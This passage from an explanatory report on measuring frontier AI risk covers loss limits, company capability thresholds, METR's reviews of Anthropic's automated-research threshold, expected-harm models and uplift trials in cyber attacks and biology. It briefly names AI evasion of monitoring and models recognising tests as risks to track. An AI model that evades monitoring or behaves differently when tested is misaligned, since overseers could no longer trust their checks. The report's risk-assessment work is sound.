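| Pretraining loss | Yes | No | Approximately, from a scaling law |
| Capability index | Yes | Yes | No |

Using compute and loss together would cover more than either alone, but it would still miss a better reinforcement learning method that uses no more compute. Only tests of the finished model can detect such an improvement.

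Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan would combine these measures with a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies wait for some time after training a new model before using it internally to develop stronger AI. This approach addresses the danger Kaplan has in mind more directly than tracking loss alone, since a model that speeds up research is a worry whatever its loss.

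The extra measures are harder to turn into a rule. A capability index has no natural unit, evasion of monitoring is hard to test in a model that may recognise the test, and METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic depended on evidence that the company mostly redacted. Companies could agree on Pachocki's limit as a single number, although it is incomplete. Kaplan's more complete set would require them to agree on four kinds of measurement and on what to do when the results conflict. Lorica nevertheless argues that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

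### Progress that waits behind a limit

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, examined a simple version of the idea, in which companies train no model with a lower loss than today's models for at least a few months. They support it but prefer other ways of slowing down.

They worry that existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit on loss. They see this as a reason to add further limits rather than reject this one, unless agreeing on loss left parties unwilling to agree on anything else.

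Their main worry is what they call overhang. A limit on loss stops companies from training better base models, but not from discovering how to do so. Unused discoveries would accumulate, and a rival could steal them, or the company could apply them all at once when the limit ends or when it decides to break its promise.

In OpenAI's 2026 trend, loss falls by about 0.156 a year. If companies stopped at a loss of 0.70 for six months while their research continued at the same pace, the first model afterwards could have a loss of about 0.62. It would skip a range where Pachocki expects new capabilities, leaving no intermediate model to study. This rough estimate of the drop is probably too high, because researchers learn a good deal from training the models that the limit would forbid, and because part of the trend may come from larger training runs.

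Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing down creates overhang. If companies move compute from research to other uses, they can move it back. If they delay using new models, the models accumulate. A loss limit may create slightly less overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because post-training would continue to improve in the open. Overhang is a reason against a limit only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good. Companies could also avoid the jump by lifting the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms, but that research is much harder for outsiders to observe than a finished model's loss.

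In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that a limit on models would let AI research continue. Stein-Perlman would prefer to cap compute or, failing that, to delay deployment. Davidmanheim would start by stopping all training until there are agreed rules.

The proposal also does not specify a referee. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set and measure every company's loss on it. Judging whether a company has met the condition for going further would be much harder. Stein-Perlman doubts anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is. A successor to chain-of-thought monitors would count as a milestone only if the referee could tell that it works on models more capable than any tested so far.

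## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

The largest AI companies base their voluntary safety rules on tests of finished models rather than on compute or loss. Each company publishes a framework that lists its capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies and finds thresholds in most of them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

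### How three companies define dangerous ability

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. It has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says a model at the High level could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could introduce unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

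Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) relies on "critical capability levels". The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the update merged misalignment and AI research into one risk domain and added "tracked capability levels".

| Company | Biology and chemistry | Cyber attack | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons; separately, replaces the rare experts that novel weapons require | No threshold | Replaces all the company's researchers at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
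| OpenAI, High | Helps a novice to create a known threat | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Helps each researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would |
| OpenAI, Critical | Helps an expert to create a highly dangerous novel threat, or does all the work itself | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Improves itself without human researchers, or produces a new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
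| Google DeepMind (2025 wording) | Helps actors with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Speeds up AI progress substantially, or automates any AI team's work at a similar cost |

Several of these definitions need a baseline, much as a statement about warming needs a pre-industrial temperature. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares a team using the model with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's High level in biology uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A fixed baseline matters because a company that compared each model only with the previous one could make many small improvements without ever crossing the threshold.

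A company can also add safeguards without a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes their cyber abilities as the strongest of any models the company had released. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, blocks many risky security tasks. Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions, and only vetted customers get direct access to it.

### From a written definition to a decision

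Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best documented, because METR has reviewed it with access to private data. Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, or if the pace of AI progress doubles compared with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it and further acceleration seems likely.

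Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A year at double the pace would multiply effective compute by 9 × 9, or about 81. Doubling the work each researcher does would not be enough by itself, because progress doesn't necessarily double when the inputs do.

Nobody can test directly whether a model could replace a research department, so Anthropic gave its models shorter research and programming tasks as a proxy. A model that fails these easy tasks probably hasn't crossed the threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has, since real research also involves choosing problems and noticing when a month's work has gone wrong.

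By February 2026 Claude scored so close to the maximum on most of these tests that the results no longer ruled anything out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic then based its determination mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. The respondents knew the models well, but they were few and worked for the company whose plans depended on the answer.

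By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The question now depended mostly on the pace of progress. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

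METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In Anthropic's example, that factor corresponds to a 76-fold gain in effective compute instead of 81-fold, a difference far too small to measure reliably. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

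Experts interpret this evidence differently. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. In November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) used METR's later assessment to conclude that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in that assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

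On 9 November Anthropic published its judgement that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day it announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic's stated basis in the filing was "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

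Using forecasts makes sense for a warning system because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is over. Anthropic admits in the filing that it has in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than test scores, and METR lists Anthropic's forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish.

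Under the policy, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans to run ambitious security projects and test its models systematically for misaligned aims. It wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. An external reviewer must examine the resulting risk reports.

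The policy recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that not even a team backed by a leading state, or the developer's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This went beyond the policy's list of company measures for this threshold, which includes no such pause. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of principles for future legislation.

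### Thresholds and temperature targets

A capability threshold is a judgement that, once a model reaches some level of ability, the harm it could do is unacceptable without stronger safeguards. Like a compute threshold, it includes no estimate of how fast harm grows with ability, or how likely harm is just below the threshold or well above it. Anthropic's threshold of twice the baseline pace of AI progress, for example, is a convenient place to draw a line and is not meant to mark a point where danger jumps.

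Governments chose their temperature targets in a similar way. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they agreed to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. These numbers were a compromise between what seemed dangerous and what seemed achievable, not the result of a discovery in physics. The 2 °C target goes back to rough suggestions from the 1970s, and small island states, which rising seas threaten most, pressed for 1.5 °C.

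A temperature target differs in that anyone can check it against estimates of the carbon dioxide concentration that would produce that warming and the damage the warming would do. At a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, carbon dioxide alone would eventually cause 1.5 °C of warming at about 396 ppm and 2 °C at about 444 ppm, so today's concentration lies between the two. Barrage and Nordhaus's damage curve gives a loss of 0.8% of output at 1.5 °C and 1.4% at 2 °C, so the extra half degree costs about 0.6% of output. Bilal and Känzig's latest estimate, over 20% of GDP per degree, would make it more than 10%. These damage estimates differ widely, but a government that wants to move the target can at least see what the disagreement is about.

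Nothing comparable to climate sensitivity exists for the AI thresholds. If Anthropic changed its limit from a doubling of the pace to a tripling, a catastrophe would probably become more likely, but nobody could put an agreed number on the increase. The same goes for raising the biology threshold from people with an undergraduate science degree to people with a doctorate.

It is also hard to tell when global warming has crossed a threshold. Average temperature in 2024 was more than 1.5 °C above that of the late nineteenth century, but scientists don't count one hot year as crossing the 1.5 °C threshold, because temperature varies naturally. The IPCC uses 20-year averages, so scientists can only confirm a crossing about a decade late unless they combine measurements with forecasts. Anthropic has the same choice between evidence that arrives late and predictions, but climate forecasters have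 a tested model of why temperature is rising.

### Crossings that nobody could rule out

Anthropic's original policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the biological-weapons threshold, though it had not established that the model had done so. It had ruled out a crossing for every earlier model.

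Anthropic's policy at the time allowed the weaker ASL-2 safeguards only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Uncertainty about those abilities therefore counted in favour of the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. These include programs called classifiers, which block dangerous conversations, and better defences against theft of the model.

OpenAI acted on similar grounds two months later. It had warned in June of the biological risk from its coming models, and it rated ChatGPT Agent, released in July, as High (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). OpenAI called the rating a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

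Cybersecurity followed the same course, but faster. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. By November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%, as Axios reports, and OpenAI began planning as if every new model could reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI rated models up to and including GPT-5.6-Sol as High, but in 2026, after further tests and expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a newer model.

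*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the company had not yet said how it would respond to Critical capabilities. High capabilities in biology, by contrast, require security controls and, before release, safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's rules were therefore less detailed for the Critical level, which its models were approaching, than for the High level, which they had already reached.

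Anthropic is now more certain in its judgement about the lower biological threshold. In its September system card, the company judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model still cannot replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. It kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous model.

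Most discussion of thresholds concerns whether a model has crossed one, but a company can determine that correctly and still fail to keep the required safeguards working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the protections that the biological threshold required. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report.

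### Who sets and judges the thresholds

The main defence of capability thresholds is that they let a company act on evidence without a full model of the risk. A company can test a model's abilities before releasing it, but how many people would use it to attack someone, and how, is largely unknown. Anthropic didn't need to estimate expected deaths before strengthening its safeguards in 2025. Anthropic also says its earlier policy worked as a "forcing function" because the prospect of reaching a threshold pushed staff to finish difficult safety work in time, and the experience with Opus 4 fits that account.

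The clearest weakness is that the developer writes the definition, chooses the tests and judges the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board approves changes to the policy. According to the commentary on Google DeepMind's version 3.1, that framework also relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

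Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists revisions since February to the company's thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons. A revision can be reasonable, particularly when the old tests no longer work, but it makes the company's determinations before and after the change harder to compare.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically has not. If he is right, companies act mainly on their general sense of danger, and written thresholds add less than they appear to. He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count,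 because doing so is what makes the threshold a commitment.

Anthropic has already loosened one commitment. According to GovAI, its first policy required the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated Anthropic's own plans from recommendations that it would follow only if others did. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and points out that the earlier commitments were never as binding as they seemed, because the company could always revise its policy.

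Outside review answers part of the criticism. Anthropic's policy now requires it when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important parts. The reviewer receives a nearly complete report and can publish disagreements. METR's 2026 reviews show that such disagreements can reach the public. But the reviewer cannot change the company's decision, and readers may still see too little evidence to judge who is right.

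### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

A risk threshold sets a maximum probability for a given amount of harm. Aviation regulators have long used such thresholds, requiring, for example, that the chance of a failure that would destroy a large aircraft be below about one in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers can work back from that limit to how reliable each part has to be.

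*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes that AI companies use limits on risk to help set their capability thresholds. A company would first decide, for example, how much its model may raise the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. After using this limit to help set its capability thresholds, it would rely mainly on those thresholds for everyday decisions, since risk estimates for AI are still unreliable. The paper says regulators should eventually set the risk limits, because they have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

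Suppose that 50 groups a year try to make a weapon that could kill a million people, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The total risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year. If a government allows AI to add at most another 1 in 2,000, the capability threshold is a model that doubles each group's chance. If there are 500 such groups, the threshold under the same limit is a model that raises each group's chance by only 10%. A company that doesn't know how many groups are trying cannot tell which threshold it needs.

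No leading developer has published a threshold derived in this way. Anthropic's definition of novel weapons gives a scale of harm, comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but no probability. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest because it refers to "expected harm", which is a probability multiplied by an amount of harm. Google DeepMind (2025) also says its assessments include explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, but the definitions of its levels give no number for how much expected harm is too much. Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are expected to define their risk tiers by capability and may also include estimates of risk.

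## From capability to expected harm

To derive a capability threshold from a limit on expected harm, someone has to estimate expected harm, which is also what an AI damage function would do. For harm that people cause with AI's help, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four terms:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

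AI can change every term in an estimate of expected harm from attacks. People who lacked the skill to attack may now try, and groups that already attack can automate the work and try more often. A model can help attackers past steps where they used to fail, though defenders also use AI, which lowers the probability of success. If AI lets a group take on larger or better-defended victims, each successful attack does more damage.

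### An example with invented numbers

Every number in this table is invented. The table covers criminal groups that break into company networks, and a hacking benchmark on which one AI model scores 40% and a later model scores 80%.

| Invented case | Groups | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 4 | 25% | $1 million | $100 million |
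| Model scoring 40% | 100 | 4 | 30% | $1 million | $120 million |
| Model scoring 80% | 100 | 4 | 40% | $1 million | $160 million |
| Same model, more groups | 1,000 | 4 | 40% | $1 million | $1.6 billion |
| Same model, more groups, larger victims | 1,000 | 4 | 40% | $10 million | $16 billion |

Doubling the benchmark score raises expected harm by a third. The number of groups and the damage per success, which the benchmark doesn't measure, together change expected harm by a factor of 100. Because the terms multiply, a 10% change in any of them has the same effect. But a probability that starts at 25% can at most quadruple, while the other terms have no such limit.

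The fourth row is probably too high, because newcomers would be less skilled than the original groups. If the 900 new groups succeeded only 5% of the time, the total would be $340 million instead of $1.6 billion. The terms also affect each other, since more people will try something that has become easier. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture this.

The benchmark score can matter more when an attack has many steps. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of success, the overall chance is about 3%. If AI raises one of them to 90%, the overall chance is still under 6%, but if it raises all five, the overall chance is 59%. A model that is good at only one part of an attack may therefore add much less risk than one that is good at every part.

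Averages also hide rare disasters. If one success in a thousand brought down a power grid and cost $10 billion, that alone would add $10 million to the average damage per success. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates the total risk when damage is distributed this way and recommend modelling extreme cases separately.

### Asking experts what a benchmark score means

Someone still has to convert a benchmark score, such as 40%, into a probability of success, such as 30%. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to do this for one part of an attack. In the scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing messages to an S&P 500 company, installs malware, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the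 group successfully makes and deploys the malware, given that the phishing has worked and the group has full access to the AI model. Professional forecasters in another study had put that chance at 25% without AI.

The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. It lists the fastest human team's time on each task, a rough measure of difficulty. Murray and colleagues picked five tasks with times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each one, they asked the experts to suppose it was the hardest task an AI model could solve, and to estimate the group's chance of success with that model.

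The online workshop lasted two hours. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per task: seven and a half to read the material and write down an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to reach agreement. Nine of the 20 invited experts attended. Two left after an hour, and Murray and colleagues excluded two others who had misread the question, so five people supplied the estimates for the harder tasks.

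These are the average revised estimates of those five for the first four tasks.

| Fastest human time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

The combined estimate was 30 to 35% with the models of the time, which could reliably solve tasks of up to about half an hour, and 40 to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Cyber scores have risen quickly since then, so frontier models are probably at or near that level now. If nothing else in the scenario changed, an increase from 25% to between 40 and 65% would multiply expected harm by 1.6 to 2.6.

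That looks more precise than climate damage estimates, but it covers only one of the scenario's six components. If all six were uncertain by the same ratio and the errors were all in the same direction, the overall estimate would be uncertain by a factor of about 18.

The groups disagreed about what the tasks measure. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues point out that more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't settle this, and suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements matter in the real world.

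Group A's estimate also dropped from the second task to the third, although the third took human teams three times as long. One expert thought the third task was more tedious than difficult and required less creativity. Some participants, however, felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The study used five people and 15 minutes per task, so it is better evidence that the procedure can work than that any of its percentages are right.

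### Nine models of cyber attack

SaferAI later extended the approach from one step to whole attacks. Its researchers first use past cases and threat reports to estimate each term without AI, then ask an expert to check the estimates. To test these checks, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, including three they had deliberately falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three.

Experts then estimate how the terms change with AI. For each term, they give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. A computer draws thousands of sets of values from the resulting distributions and runs each set through the formula, which produces a range for the annual harm. All the values in a set come from the same expert, so that one person's optimism or pessimism carries through the whole calculation instead of averaging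 out.

Completing a single model this way can take scarce experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues tried using a language model instead. They had it play five invented cybersecurity experts, including a specialist in simulated attacks, and averaged the answers. In their checks, the language model could judge how hard a Cybench task was from its description. Its estimates of AI's help rose with task difficulty and changed sensibly when the researchers made the attacker more skilled or the defences stronger. Its answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when it used one benchmark rather than another that measures similar skills.

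These tests mostly show that the stand-in is consistent, but a badly biased estimator can also be consistent. The comparison with people is more informative. In the malware study, the stand-in's estimates and reasons closely matched those of one of the two expert groups, so it reproduced one side of the disagreement without resolving it. Five roles played by one language model are also much less independent than five people. Nobody has compared the estimates with the outcomes of real attacks.

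*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect on one of them in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The language model produced a large number of estimates, and one expert checked them for implausible values.

The human experts disagreed far more about quantities (the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage) than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark task got harder. The language model's probabilities were close to theirs, but its quantities were often much lower, and it was more certain than they were. So the terms with the most influence in the invented example are also the ones that experts find hardest to estimate and on which the model's estimates are least like theirs.

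In seven of the nine attacks, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated harm. Systems that could solve every benchmark task raised it significantly further. No single term was responsible for most of the increase, and neither beginners nor experts consistently benefited more from AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and publish them so that others can say which ones they dispute.

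### Measuring uplift in cyber attacks

An uplift trial replaces the expert's guess with a measurement. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare how many in each group complete the task. They assign people at random because those who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned such a trial from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them had access to leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

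AI made little statistically significant difference to whether people completed the attacks. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical training. Novices who completed an attack did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but that difference was not significant either. Half the participants with AI ran into refusals, so the results reflect the models' safeguards as well as their abilities.

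Novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and a reason to keep going. If that carries over to real criminals, AI may mainly affect how many people try at this level, which a trial with a fixed number of participants cannot measure.

### Trials in biology

The newest result in biology, from November 2026, changes how to read the largest laboratory trial so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five standard laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. All of them could search the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading AI models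 with the biological safety filters switched off.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by three quarters or increased it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. Nine successes in total are too few to narrow that range.

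Other comparisons favored the group with AI. On one core task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

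*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a review for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, identified flawed planning as a cause. One task began with a planning step at the computer, and the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting it right. The review found that only 29 went into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Many readers of the original results had concluded that the obstacle was tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people only get by doing laboratory work.

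That is a success rate of 41% for the practical part, compared with 21% if all 56 had had a workable plan. The people who planned correctly may also have been the most capable, in which case the others would have done worse even with the right plan. But a better model would help with planning, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025.

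Uplift was much larger in a study done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those limited to the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

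The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten participants alternated between using AI and working without it in a fixed order, and only the 47 who did the programming and long-form tasks were randomly assigned. Still, the difference between a factor of 4.16 at the computer and about 1.4 in the laboratory, with models of roughly the same generation, is too large to ignore. A damage function based on the first number would predict much more harm. Laboratory work is closer to what an attacker would have to do, though the trial also left out obtaining materials, avoiding the police, and releasing anything.

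### Why a trial dates quickly

METR (2026) draws practical lessons from the laboratory trial, which METR helped run. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still working. Staffing was a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a major biology benchmark, but it took a team of four more than a year.

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial's last session. If the time horizon of the best models has kept doubling every three and a half months, as METR estimates, it has grown about twentyfold since that session. The estimate mostly concerns software, and nobody knows how it translates to laboratory work, but the models in the trial are certainly far behind those in use now.

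As models improve, negative results become outdated faster than positive ones. The 2025 model in the trial did not clearly help novices, which leaves open whether a better model would. If it had clearly helped them, a better model would almost certainly help them too.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quick benchmarks to cover the models released in between. This schedule only works if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which is impossible once anyone can download the model. METR also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because they take months to develop. Even a good trial may underestimate what people could do with more practice. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with AI never showed the AI a picture of their work. Trials with teams of experts, who might gain the ability to make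 something new, would be much harder to run.

Another way to keep up is to compare models with each other. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Repeating such comparisons could link each generation of models to the next, as long as the task stayed hard enough. However, small errors would compound with each link, and a ratio between two models doesn't measure how much either one helps over having no AI.

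If researchers knew how benchmark scores relate to success in the laboratory, they would not need to run a trial for every model. The Hewlett Foundation has given Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia $3.4 million to study this relationship, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

### From uplift to outbreaks

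Trials measure the probability of success but not the number of attackers or the damage. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people for forecasts that take these into account. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The participants predicted the result of the laboratory trial and the risk that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. A major outbreak meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

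The median forecast for that risk was 0.3%. Parry and colleagues then asked how it would change if a repeat of the trial had different results. If 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, against 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. Each doubling of novices' success rate therefore multiplies the estimated risk of an outbreak by about 1.4 to 1.6.

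This relation is the closest thing to a sensitivity parameter for AI misuse, because it converts novices' skill, which researchers can measure, into the risk that people care about. It also makes some sense, because risk grows more slowly than skill, as we would expect if most of the risk comes from laboratory accidents and trained people.

The level of risk is far less certain than the slope. In the original survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference. By comparison, climate damage estimates for 3 °C of warming differ by a factor of about 25. The 0.3% is also a probability, not an expected harm. An outbreak that kills 100,000 people counts the same as one that kills 10 million, so the damage term is still missing.

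The forecasters predicted the trial's result poorly. Their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, five times the actual figure. Superforecasters predicted 16% and virologists 40%, although the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. The virologists' error raises doubts about SaferAI's method, which relies on specialists. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk to 0.2%. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, but they made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the failures to mistakes that newer models avoid.

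### Looking for the effect in real losses

Records of actual harm could provide a second line of evidence, as the temperature record does for climate sensitivity. So far, the records for AI can rule out only very large effects.

Cybercrime has the most data, since it already causes damage that Murray and colleagues put in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If AI multiplied that tenfold, the increase would be obvious, and they say its absence would be strong evidence against a model that predicted it. But if annual losses were $500 billion and AI added $10 billion, the increase would be only 2%. Losses can easily change by more than that because of ransom sizes, spending on defence or the rules for reporting attacks, so AI could be doing serious damage without a noticeable change in the total.

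Counting incidents that involve AI avoids this problem but creates others. An attacker who used a chatbot to write a phishing message might have succeeded without it, so the count can include harm that AI didn't cause. It would rise with the number of users even if AI gave criminals no advantage. The count also depends on where misuse can be detected, since a company can monitor its own service but not a model that someone has downloaded.

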